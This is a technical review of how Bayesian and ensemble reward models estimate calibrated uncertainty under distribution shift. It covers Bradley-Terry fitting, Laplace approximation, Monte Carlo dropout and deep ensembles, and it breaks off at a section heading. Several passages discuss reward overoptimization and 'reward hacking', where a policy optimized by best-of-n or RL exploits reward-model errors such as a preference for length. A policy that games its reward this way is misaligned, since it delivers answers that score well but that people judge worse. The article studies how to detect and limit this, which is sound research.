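# Calibration of Bayesian and ensemble reward models under distribution shift

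## Reward models and what calibrated uncertainty means

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, that estimates how good people would judge the response to be. Developers use reward models in place of human judges because training a language model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes far more judgments than people can supply. An ordinary reward model doesn't indicate where its errors are large. Several methods add an uncertainty estimate, usually a standard deviation or an interval around each score. This uncertainty is calibrated when it matches the errors that actually occur. Calibration is fairly easy to check on text that resembles the training data, but it is harder to check and matters more under distribution shift, when the prompts or responses differ from that data.

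### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

The training data are comparisons. A rater looks at a prompt $x$ and two responses and picks the better one, which gives a record $(x, y^+, y^-)$ with the preferred response marked. To turn such choices into scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rank sports teams. It assigns each response a positive strength $u$ and sets its chance of winning equal to its share of the pair's total strength. With the reward $r$ defined as the logarithm of $u$, this becomes

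$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal rewards mean an even chance. A lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 means 95%.

The network itself is usually a language model with one extra linear layer that outputs the score, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues describe in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing

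$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^+) - r(x_i, y_i^-)\big).$$

A pair adds almost nothing to this loss when the preferred response scores much higher than the other, and a lot when it scores much lower.

Sun, Shen and Ton spell out the formula's assumptions about raters in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024). Each response has one fixed true value, each rater adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between a rater's biases on two responses follows a logistic distribution. They also point out that in reward modelling a given response typically appears in only one comparison, while a public leaderboard that ranks 130 chatbots with the same formula had over 1.7 million comparisons, more than 26,000 per chatbot on average. A response's score therefore depends almost entirely on the network's generalization from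 other text, which tends to fail on unfamiliar inputs.

### Only differences in reward have a meaning

Take any reward function and add to it a quantity $C(x)$ that depends on the prompt but not on the response. In the Bradley–Terry formula $C(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels:

$$\big(r(x,y_1) + C(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_2) + C(x)\big) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

Both functions predict the same choices and have the same loss, so we cannot distinguish them using comparisons between responses to one prompt. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues show that several common kinds of data, including comparisons, leave the reward partly undetermined even in unlimited quantity. This uncertainty is harmless when choosing among responses to a single prompt, because the constant shifts all their rewards equally.

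It does matter for uncertainty. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and measured how much they disagreed on the four parts of RewardBench, a standard test set of response pairs. They computed the variance across models for the better response's score and for its lead over the worse response. Scores ran from 1 to 20.

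| RewardBench part | Median variance of the score | Median variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Chat-hard | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 |

On reasoning prompts, the ten models' scores differ widely, but the difference between the scores of the two responses in a pair is almost the same across models. The two responses may also resemble each other, in which case subtracting their scores cancels any shared error along with the constant. On chat prompts, about a third of the variance remains after the subtraction, so the disagreement there is partly real.

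An arbitrary constant also distorts any rule that penalizes disagreement. Suppose that, without the constants, several reward models disagree about response A with a standard deviation of 1 and about response B with a standard deviation of 2. A rule that subtracts the standard deviation from the average score lowers B's score by one point more than A's. Now give each model its own independent constant for that prompt, with a standard deviation of 5. The standard deviations become $\sqrt{26} \approx 5.1$ and $\sqrt{29} \approx 5.4$, so the rule lowers B's score by only 0.3 points more than A's. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) notes that taking the median or minimum across models is meaningless when the constants differ, and adds a small term to the loss, $(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-))^2$, that pulls the sum of each pair's rewards towards zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison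 of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, applies a similar term to its ensembles and warns that people often leave it out, which can inflate the standard deviations. But the term acts only on training pairs. On a new prompt the constant again depends on how each network generalizes, so the uncertainty about the difference between two responses' rewards is still safer to use.

### Missing knowledge and divided raters

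A reward model's uncertainty can be epistemic or aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty is the kind that more data could remove. If a model trained on English news summaries has to score a legal contract in Portuguese, for example, comparisons of such contracts would remove much of the uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data one collects. If a hundred raters compare two birthday poems and split evenly, the model may learn this split exactly and still be unable to predict which poem the next rater will choose.

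The distinction has an exact form. A Bayesian treatment replaces the single fitted reward function with a posterior, a probability distribution over reward functions given the data and a prior. Each function drawn from the posterior gives its own probability $p$ that the first response wins. If $Y$ is 1 when a rater picks that response and 0 otherwise, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(p)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\,p(1-p)\,]}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

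For the poems, every draw gives $p = 0.5$, so the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 0.25. For the contracts, half the draws might give 0.95 and half 0.05. The average prediction is still 0.5 and the total variance is still 0.25, but about 0.20 of that variance is epistemic. Because the predicted probability is 50% in both cases, a reward model needs another output to report its epistemic uncertainty.

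The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the statistical model. Under Bradley–Terry, the reward is a fixed number and all the randomness is in the rater's choice, so any uncertainty about the reward itself is epistemic, as *RewardUQ* points out. Other designs let the reward vary. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) uses several networks that each output a distribution of scores. The spread of each distribution represents variation in human preference, and disagreement between the networks represents epistemic uncertainty. Data with one label per pair are a weak basis for estimating variation in preference, because a single vote does not show whether other raters would have agreed. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) therefore uses datasets in which several people judged each pair, and trains on the share of votes.

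### Three demands on an uncertainty estimate

People use "calibration" for at least three properties.

One is correct preference probabilities. Among all the pairs where the model gives a response an 80% chance, raters should prefer that response 80% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins $B_m$ and averages the gap between predicted and observed frequency:

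$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\text{observed}(B_m) - \text{predicted}(B_m)\,\big|.$$

Another meaning is that the predicted uncertainty matches the size of the error. Across inputs where the model predicts a standard deviation of 0.5, the root-mean-square error of its rewards should be about 0.5. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026), from computational chemistry, measures this by binning inputs by predicted uncertainty and comparing the predicted variance in each bin with the actual squared error. This is hard to do for reward models because nobody observes the true reward. *RewardUQ* instead converts upper and lower bounds on two rewards into bounds on the preference probability, then checks whether the observed frequencies fall within them.

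The remaining property is correct ranking, which means that inputs with higher stated uncertainty should have larger errors. Rank correlation between uncertainty and error measures this property. The "sparsification" test also measures it, by discarding the most uncertain inputs step by step and comparing how fast the remaining error falls with how fast it falls when the inputs with the largest errors are discarded first. *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (2024) compared such measures on synthetic data and found the sparsification score more robust than rank correlation.

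An uncertainty estimate can meet one demand and fail another. A model that gives every pair a 50% chance has an ECE of zero if the test set contains each pair in both orders, yet it can't tell which response is better. Multiplying accurate standard deviations by ten preserves their ranking but makes them ten times too large. Giving every input the same standard deviation, equal to the overall root-mean-square error, makes the size right on average but removes the ranking. Bounds on a probability that always run from 0 to 1 can never be wrong, so *RewardUQ* also counts how often a model is confident and mistaken, meaning that the two reward intervals do not overlap but the order is wrong.

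How well calibrated the uncertainty must be depends on its use. Choosing which pairs to send to raters for labelling requires only that the pairs be ranked correctly by uncertainty. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the reward also requires the standard deviations to be correct up to a constant factor. The developer can tune the multiplier to correct an error of scale that is the same everywhere, but this can't fix standard deviations that are right on familiar text and three times too small on unfamiliar text.

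### Unfamiliar inputs, and optimization as a source of them

Some unfamiliar inputs arise when users bring prompts on new subjects, or when a newer language model writes in a style that the raters never compared. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews a finding by Ovadia and colleagues that the calibration of ordinary classifiers worsens under shift even where accuracy partly holds up. A reward model may therefore be poorly calibrated on new pairs even if it still ranks most of them correctly.

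Optimizing against the reward model also produces unfamiliar inputs, and it favours responses whose reward the model overestimates. One of the two main forms of optimization is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model (the policy) writes $n$ responses to a prompt and the one the reward model scores highest becomes the output. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The usual measure of how far the output distribution moves from the original policy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between the new and old probabilities of a response. For best-of-n, it is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 1.8 for $n = 16$ and 5.9 for $n = 1000$.

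Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights instead. It looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting policy. The subtracted term is the KL penalty. A smaller $\beta$ permits a larger departure, and so more optimization pressure. KL is a fair gauge of that pressure only within one method, since Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that reinforcement learning uses up far more of it than best-of-n does.

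Either method raises a score called the proxy reward. Developers want to raise the true reward, but experimenters often use a gold reward from a separate, usually larger model in its place. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true or gold reward falls. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues call the point where the decline begins the "hacking threshold".

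A score is the true reward plus an error, so picking high scores favors both good responses and responses whose error happens to be positive. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder is usually the one who overestimated most. In the extreme case where 100 responses have equal quality and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation 1, the highest score is too high by about 2.5 on average. An interval that covers the true reward for 95% of these responses misses it for the highest-scoring one about 92% of the time, because the 95% coverage applies to responses picked at random, not to those selected for their high scores.

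An exact Bayesian posterior with a correct prior would avoid this problem because it pulls high scores back towards the average. If rewards and errors are normally distributed with equal variance, Gao and colleagues' formula implies that half of any apparent gain is error, and the posterior would halve the gain to correct for this. Practical methods only approximate the posterior, so they don't guarantee the right correction.

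However, discounting alone does not explain a fall in the true reward, because in that formula the true reward still rises with the proxy, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to distribution shift. They use answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may extend the rule to lengths at which it no longer holds, and a policy optimized against that model will produce answers of those lengths.

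The distribution of the errors also matters. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that best-of-n keeps improving as $n$ grows if the errors are normally distributed and independent of a bounded true reward. If the errors are independent but have sufficiently heavy tails, meaning that huge errors are not so rare, best-of-n eventually returns to the quality of a random response. If errors are largest for the worst responses, even normally distributed errors can make best-of-n worse than random. The last case is the worrying one because strange responses may well be both poor and hard to score.

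Gui and colleagues also show why average calibration can mislead here. At $n = 64$, the selected response comes from the top 1% of scores nearly half the time, so a fault confined to that 1% barely changes an average over all responses but can determine which one is selected. The problem was less severe in their real data than in their theory. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses per prompt, such failures were rare and all occurred in code generation. The tasks had checkable answers and the pools were small, so reward models could do worse in open-ended chat under heavy optimization.

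A KL penalty discourages every departure from the starting policy, including the clear improvements that Eisenstein and colleagues say one wants. Uncertainty estimates could allow a more selective approach. In a toy example from Banerjee and colleagues, the worst of three possible responses has the noisiest score. Over 1,000 simulated draws of the scores, optimizing on the scores alone left the policy worse than its starting point 39% of the time. Taking the variances into account cut this to 0.15%. However, the simulation used the correct variances, which a reward model would have to estimate.

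## How the four kinds of uncertainty estimate are computed

Of the variances that a reward model could estimate, the most useful is that of the difference $\Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$, in which the arbitrary constant cancels. It depends on how the errors in the two rewards move together:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\Delta) = \operatorname{Var}(r_1) + \operatorname{Var}(r_2) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(r_1, r_2).$$

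Separate standard deviations for the two responses leave out the covariance between their errors. *RewardUQ* gives each response an interval and finds the largest plausible lead by subtracting the bottom of one interval from the top of the other, which amounts to adding the two standard deviations. If each is 2 and the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the sum is 4, while the true standard deviation of the difference is about 0.9.

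Each of the methods below can give the variance of $\Delta$ directly. The Laplace approximation and its last-layer version put a Gaussian distribution on the network's weights and derive the variance by formula. Dropout and ensembles produce a set of reward functions, so one computes $\Delta$ under each and takes the variance.

### Laplace approximation

Training a reward model ends at the weights $\theta^*$ that minimize

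$$J(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma(\Delta_i(\theta)) + \frac{1}{2\gamma^2}\|\theta\|^2,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the preferred response's lead in training pair $i$. The last term is weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, explain that it corresponds to a Gaussian prior with variance $\gamma^2$ on every weight. The sum is the negative log-likelihood, so the posterior is proportional to $e^{-J(\theta)}$. Nobody can compute this distribution exactly for a large network. The Laplace approximation, which goes back to the 18th century, replaces it with a Gaussian that matches it near $\theta^*$.

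The first step is to expand $J$ around the minimum. The slope there is zero, so the leading term is quadratic:

$$J(\theta) \approx J(\theta^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta^*)^\top H\,(\theta - \theta^*).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Putting this approximation into $e^{-J(\theta)}$ gives a Gaussian with mean $\theta^*$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. With a single weight and a curvature of 4, the variance is 1/4 and the standard deviation is 0.5. A sharper minimum means the data constrain the weight more tightly. The loss has to be summed over pairs, because averaging it, as in ordinary training, would divide the curvature by $n$ and make the uncertainty far too large.

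For comparisons, the Hessian is approximately

$$H \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)\, g_i g_i^\top + \frac{1}{\gamma^2} I,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of $\Delta_i$ with respect to the weights and $p_i = \sigma(\Delta_i)$. The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.25 for a pair that the model considers even and less than 0.05 for one it calls at 95%. A comparison with a nearly certain outcome therefore narrows the posterior very little.

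The exact Hessian contains a further term with the network's own second derivatives. Practitioners usually drop it, a step known as the Gauss–Newton approximation, because it is too expensive to compute. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, argue that this amounts to changing the model: the remaining formula is exactly right for a network whose output is a linear function of its weights. They conclude that predictions should use the same linearized network. For a new pair with gradient $g_*$, the difference is then a linear function of Gaussian weights, and its variance is

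$$v = g_*^\top H^{-1} g_*.$$

The obvious alternative, drawing weights from the Gaussian and running the full network with each draw, tends to work badly. Immer and colleagues illustrate the reason with a two-weight model of labels that switch from 0 to 1 at a threshold. The true posterior is lopsided and the Gaussian is symmetric, so some of the drawn weights lie where the true posterior has almost no mass, and the full network makes wildly wrong predictions with them. The linearized network, with the same Gaussian, came close to a reference computed from 100,000 samples from a slow but accurate method.

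A Hessian over all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so it has to be approximated further. One option is to keep only the diagonal, which ignores how errors in different weights offset each other. Daxberger and colleagues found this significantly worse than Kronecker factorization. Kronecker factorization treats layers separately and writes each layer's block of the Hessian as a Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries with about 34 million. Another option is to compute the Hessian for only some of the weights, such as the last layer or a LoRA adapter, which is a small set of low-rank weights trained while the rest of the model stays fixed.

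The method needs no second training run. After ordinary training, it computes the curvature in one pass over the data, which software such as *laplax* (2025) automates. Each prediction then needs the gradient of $\Delta$, which takes a backward pass through the network if all the weights are uncertain.

On a very unfamiliar response, much of the stated uncertainty may come from the prior variance $\gamma^2$, a number the developer chose. In a direction of weight space that no training pair constrains, the sum adds nothing to $H$, so the variance is $\gamma^2$ times the squared gradient in that direction. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) proves for one class of networks that confidence falls steadily as $\gamma^2$ rises. A value near zero leaves confidence close to the original network's, while a very large one makes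 the model underconfident on familiar inputs too. Developers often tune $\gamma^2$ on held-out data or by the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training data averaged over the prior. If the held-out data resemble the training data, neither method checks the variance against errors on unfamiliar text.

The Laplace approximation also omits every solution far from $\theta^*$, because the curvature at one minimum carries no information about the others. Retraining the same network might produce different weights that fit the comparisons equally well but score unusual responses differently.

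### The same calculation with fixed features

Write the reward model's final linear layer as $r(x,y) = w^\top \phi(x,y)$, where the feature vector $\phi$ comes from the rest of the network. The last-layer method treats only $w$ as uncertain. The difference between two responses is $\Delta = w^\top\delta$, with $\delta = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)$, so its gradient with respect to $w$ is just $\delta$. The earlier formulas become

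$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)\,\delta_i\delta_i^\top + \frac{1}{\gamma^2}I, \qquad v = \delta_*^\top H^{-1}\delta_*.$$

This is Bayesian logistic regression on feature differences. The model is linear in $w$, so the linearization and the Gauss–Newton Hessian are exact, but the Gaussian posterior is still an approximation.

Suppose a reward model has a single feature with $\gamma^2 = 1$, and its 100 training pairs all have $\delta = 1$ and a fitted probability of 80%. Each pair adds 0.16 to the curvature, so $H = 16 + 1 = 17$, and a new pair with $\delta = 1$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1/17} \approx 0.24$. With 400 such training pairs, the standard deviation falls to 0.12. A new pair with $\delta = 3$ has three times the standard deviation because its feature difference is three times as large. If a second feature never varied within a training pair, a new pair that differed by 1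 in that feature alone would keep its prior standard deviation of 1, however many pairs the raters judged.

A feature can fail to vary within a pair because it records the prompt, which both responses share. Such a feature cancels in $\Delta$, but *RewardUQ* computes the uncertainty of each response separately, as $\sqrt{\phi^\top H^{-1}\phi}$, so the feature adds its full prior variance no matter how much data there is. This is another form of the arbitrary constant. *RewardUQ* also sets every factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ to 1, a shortcut from earlier work that lets $H$ be updated with less computation as new comparisons arrive. The factor never exceeds 0.25, so the shortcut overstates the information from every pair by a factor of at least 4, and by a factor of about 21 when $p_i$ is 95%. A multiplier on the intervals can correct only the part of this error that is common to all pairs.

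With 4,096 features, $H$ has about 17 million entries, small enough for an ordinary computer to invert. The network already computes the features when it scores a response, so the variance requires only one extra matrix–vector product. In timing tests by Daxberger and colleagues, the last-layer method took negligibly more time than a single network, while deep ensembles and two other Bayesian methods took two to five times as long in training and prediction.

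Kristiadi and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect that a Gaussian on the last layer alone can limit overconfidence. Their networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, and such networks can become arbitrarily confident as an input is scaled up and away from the training data. With the Gaussian, as the features grow, the score and its standard deviation grow at the same rate, so their ratio levels off and the confidence stays below a limit less than 100%. However, the theorem describes inputs that are geometrically far from the training data. Strange text need not have large features, and if the network maps it to the features of ordinary text, the last-layer variance stays small.

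*Laplace Redux* tested the method on shifted data, but not on reward models. In one experiment, networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, classified images from other datasets. The table gives their average confidence on these unfamiliar images and the AUROC, here the chance that a random CIFAR-10 image receives higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one.

| Method | Confidence on unfamiliar images | AUROC |
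|---|---|---|
| Single network | 76.1% | 92.1% |
| Deep ensemble | 65.4% | 94.0% |
| Last-layer Laplace, default version | 69.0% | 92.2% |
| Last-layer Laplace, version most robust to shift | 55.7% | 92.4% |

The last version cut confidence by 20 percentage points but hardly improved the ordering of familiar and unfamiliar images. The ensemble reduced confidence less but separated the two groups better. Lower confidence may be enough for a rule that abstains below a fixed confidence, but the ordering matters more when deciding which of many responses to distrust.

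Daxberger and colleagues also used five datasets with realistic shifts, including two text datasets (online comments about different demographic groups and product reviews by different users). Last-layer Laplace was much better calibrated than the single network and competitive with ensembles. However, it was only competitive with temperature scaling, which divides all of a classifier's scores by the same constant, whether or not the input is familiar. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from reducing confidence in general.

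### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout sets randomly chosen units of a network to zero during training, with a new random choice, or mask, each time. Its original purpose was to prevent overfitting, and normally developers switch it off afterwards. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. For a reward model, the procedure is to sample $T$ masks, score both responses under each mask, and compute

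$$\bar\Delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t, \qquad v = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\Delta_t - \bar\Delta)^2.$$

Both responses should share a dropout mask within each pass, so that each $\Delta_t$ comes from one reward function. With separate masks, the covariance between the two scores disappears, and their variances add even where the underlying errors would cancel. Gal and Ghahramani's regression formula has another term for observation noise, which a Bradley–Terry model does not need in $v$.

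"Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" justifies the method by showing that dropout training approximates Bayesian inference. Minimizing the dropout loss amounts to searching a family of weight distributions, in which whole columns of each weight matrix are randomly zero, for the one closest in KL divergence to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process. The paper tests extrapolation on carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa. Far beyond the training period, an ordinary dropout network confidently predicted an implausible value. With dropout left on, the prediction was still implausible, but the predictions varied widely from pass to pass.

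The method requires no extra training if the network already uses dropout. Prediction takes $T$ times the computation, although the passes can run in parallel. *RewardUQ* tests a version that applies dropout only before the final layer, so the large network below that layer runs only once. In that version, the rewards come from a fine-tuned language model. A response's reward is a multiple of the log-ratio between its probability under the tuned model and under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in $\Delta$.

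The main objection is that the spread need not shrink as data accumulate. With dropout only before a linear layer, one can see this directly. If the procedure keeps each feature with probability $q$ and divides the kept ones by $q$ so that the average stays the same, the variance across masks is

$$v = \frac{1-q}{q}\sum_j w_j^2\,\delta_j^2.$$

The dropout estimate does not depend directly on the number of comparisons $n$. In the one-feature example above, a fitted probability of 80% means a weight of about 1.39, and a dropout rate of 10% then gives a standard deviation of about 0.46. If the weight stays the same, increasing the number of pairs from 100 to 400 leaves this standard deviation unchanged, whereas the standard deviation of the last-layer posterior falls from 0.24 to 0.12.

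Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove more generally that for any network, loss and fixed regularizer, training on several copies of the same dataset leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. They admit that this case is somewhat contrived, since real data do not arrive as exact copies. New comparisons can change the weights and therefore the spread, and in Gal and Ghahramani's derivation, weight decay should also be weaker when there are more data. But neither effect ties the spread to the amount of evidence as a posterior would. Learning the dropout rate from the data reduces the problem, but Osband and colleagues note that this variant has no guarantee of how closely it approximates exact inference. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep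 Ensembles*, similarly argue that any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the data. When the dropout rate is fixed in advance, they therefore find it more plausible to regard the masked networks as an ensemble with shared weights.

Dropout can also miss uncertainty between regions covered by the training data. Foong et al. (2019) prove that, for some simple datasets with two separate clusters, dropout in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units cannot both fit the data confidently and become more uncertain in the gap between the clusters. A response that mixes two familiar styles could fall into such a gap, although the proof does not extend to networks as deep as a reward model.

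### Deep ensembles

An ensemble consists of $K$ reward models trained separately. Each gives its own difference $\Delta_k$, and the uncertainty is the sample variance

$$v = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\Delta_k - \bar\Delta)^2.$$

A full ensemble of $K$ members takes $K$ times as much compute for training and prediction as a single model, and $K$ times as much memory. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five members as a default. The members can instead share one pretrained backbone, the language model from which a reward model starts, with only separate output layers or LoRA adapters trained for each. This takes considerably less compute and memory but makes the members more alike.

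The members of an ensemble have to differ in something. In a network trained from scratch, every weight can have a different random starting value, but a reward model begins from pretrained weights, so usually only the new output layer is random. Members can also train on the data in different orders, which leads the optimizer along different paths. Resampling, or bagging, gives each member its own dataset, drawn at random with replacement from the original, but each one contains only about 63% of the original examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that leaving out the rest hurt performance and that random starting values and shuffling were sufficient. Pretraining a separate backbone for each member with a different random seed takes the most compute, but it also varies what the models learn before training on any comparisons.

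Which source of disagreement matters depends on what is trained in each ensemble member. If it is only a linear layer on the same fixed features, the loss is convex, and different starting points and data orders normally lead to the same solution. Bagging is then the natural way to make the members disagree. Larger output layers can settle into different solutions, and *RewardUQ* encourages this with a penalty that pulls each layer towards its own random starting values.

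Osband and colleagues show that such a scheme is exactly Bayesian in linear regression with Gaussian noise if each member has a penalty that pulls it towards its own random draw from the prior and trains on targets with freshly added noise. If the data contribute a precision (the inverse of the variance) of 16 and the prior a precision of 1, as in the one-feature example, the correct standard deviation is 0.24. With random starting values but no added noise, it is 0.06, four times too small. In a direction without data, both versions give the prior standard deviation of 1. So an ensemble whose members differ only in their starting values can represent uncertainty in directions without data, yet badly understate the uncertainty due to noisy labels in directions with data. The discrepancy could be smaller or larger for comparisons and large networks, which depart from this simple case.

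Ensemble members may extrapolate alike even where there are no data. Osband and colleagues give the example of a learning agent that has never received a reward, whose ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere. They propose adding a different random, untrained network to each member and training the rest of the member to compensate for it on the observed data. The members' combined predictions then agree on the training examples but can differ elsewhere.

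A worked example shows how the variance affects a predicted preference. Suppose five members give reward differences of 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0. The mean is 2.0. The squared deviations sum to 2.5, and dividing by 4 gives a sample variance of 0.625. A single reward model with a difference of 2.0 would predict that the first response wins with probability $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$. To include the uncertainty, one averages the logistic function over a Gaussian with mean $m = 2$ and variance $v = 0.625$. The integral has no simple closed form, but a good approximation is

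$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(\Delta)] \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right).$$

Kristiadi and colleagues derive it by replacing the logistic function with a rescaled normal distribution function, whose average over a Gaussian is known exactly, and then switching back to the logistic function. Here the denominator is $\sqrt{1.245} \approx 1.116$, the adjusted difference is 1.79 and the probability is about 0.86. Averaging the five members' own probabilities also gives 0.86. MacKay introduced the idea of averaging a neural classifier's output in this way in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks* (1992) and called the effect "moderation". The correction moves probabilities towards 50% but never past it, so it lowers the confidence in a preference without changing which response is preferred.

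Five members are too few to measure the variance well. If they were independent draws from a Gaussian, the observed standard deviation of 0.79 would have a 95% confidence interval of 0.47 to 2.27. Across that interval, the preference probability falls from 0.87 to 0.76. Adding members narrows the interval but doesn't reveal an error that all of them share. If every member has learned that longer answers are better, all five can overrate a long, empty answer by the same amount, and the variance will be near zero.

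Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on 20 points from a noisy cubic curve and found that the spread of an ensemble's single-number predictions measured uncertainty less well than an ensemble whose members also predicted a variance. Most reward-model ensembles use the plain spread, but this finding applies to them only in part, because the predicted variance in that experiment covered observation noise, which the Bradley–Terry formula handles separately.

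### Whether a deep ensemble is Bayesian

One could treat the variance among ensemble members as epistemic uncertainty in the strict sense if the members behaved like draws from a posterior, but Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented their method as a non-Bayesian alternative. They argue that Bayesian model averaging assumes one model in the chosen class is true and spreads probability across the class only because the data have not yet identified that model. An ensemble instead combines models into a more powerful one, which can help when no model in the class is true.

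Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, reject this contrast between deep ensembles and Bayesian methods. They grant that some ensembles enlarge the set of possible models, but a deep ensemble retrains one architecture on one objective. Its members should therefore converge on the same function as data accumulate, just as a posterior does. They also argue that a Bayesian prediction is an integral over weights, and that approximating it well requires weights that contribute different predictions, but these weights don't have to be random samples from the posterior. Weights around a single minimum often represent nearly the same function, so separately trained networks may cover the posterior's important regions better than a Gaussian carefully fitted around one of them.

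Their evidence includes a one-dimensional regression problem small enough that they could compute a near-exact answer by combining 200 runs of a slow sampling method. An ensemble of 50 networks came closer to this answer than a standard variational method, which fits a simple distribution around one minimum and was extremely confident in the gaps between clusters of data. Adding members moved the ensemble's predictions closer to the near-exact answer, while drawing more samples from the variational method hardly helped. This is good evidence that ensembles can beat a single-minimum approximation, but weaker evidence for an ensemble of five reward models that start from the same backbone, since those members may never reach different regions of the posterior. Convergence with more data doesn't guarantee calibration either. In the linear example above, an ensemble without added noise also converges,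 but too quickly.

Later theory has brought the two views closer without removing this gap. *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) describes both approaches as optimization over probability distributions on the weights, and uses this description to design ensembles whose members interact during training and provably converge to a well-defined optimum. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) questions whether combining networks yields a more powerful model. It studies regressions on random features with more parameters than the data can determine, and proves that an infinite ensemble makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. Finite ensembles quickly approach a single model with the same total number of parameters. If large networks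 behave similarly, averaging an ensemble's rewards has little advantage over using one bigger reward model, and the reason to use an ensemble is the information provided by disagreement among its members.

*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) gives the most Bayesian interpretation of deep ensembles. It shows that an ensemble performs exact Bayesian averaging if the prior is learned from the data. That prior, however, is a mixture of point masses, so it puts all its probability on a few weight settings. An ensemble can therefore be exactly Bayesian in this sense and still be badly calibrated, because the prior gives no probability to the possibility that the functions those settings define are all wrong in the same way.

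## How calibration is tested when the true posterior is unknown

The most direct check on any of these methods would be to compare its posterior with the exact one. But the exact posterior can't be computed for a large network, because Bayes' rule requires integrating the likelihood times the prior over all possible weights. Sampling methods avoid this integral because they use only the ratio of the posterior density at two points, in which the integral cancels. However, the samples have to cover every region that holds much of the posterior's mass, which takes far too much computation for a large network. The last-layer method is an exception, since a posterior over a few thousand weights is easy to sample, but that posterior doesn't include uncertainty about the features.

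### Near-exact posteriors of small networks

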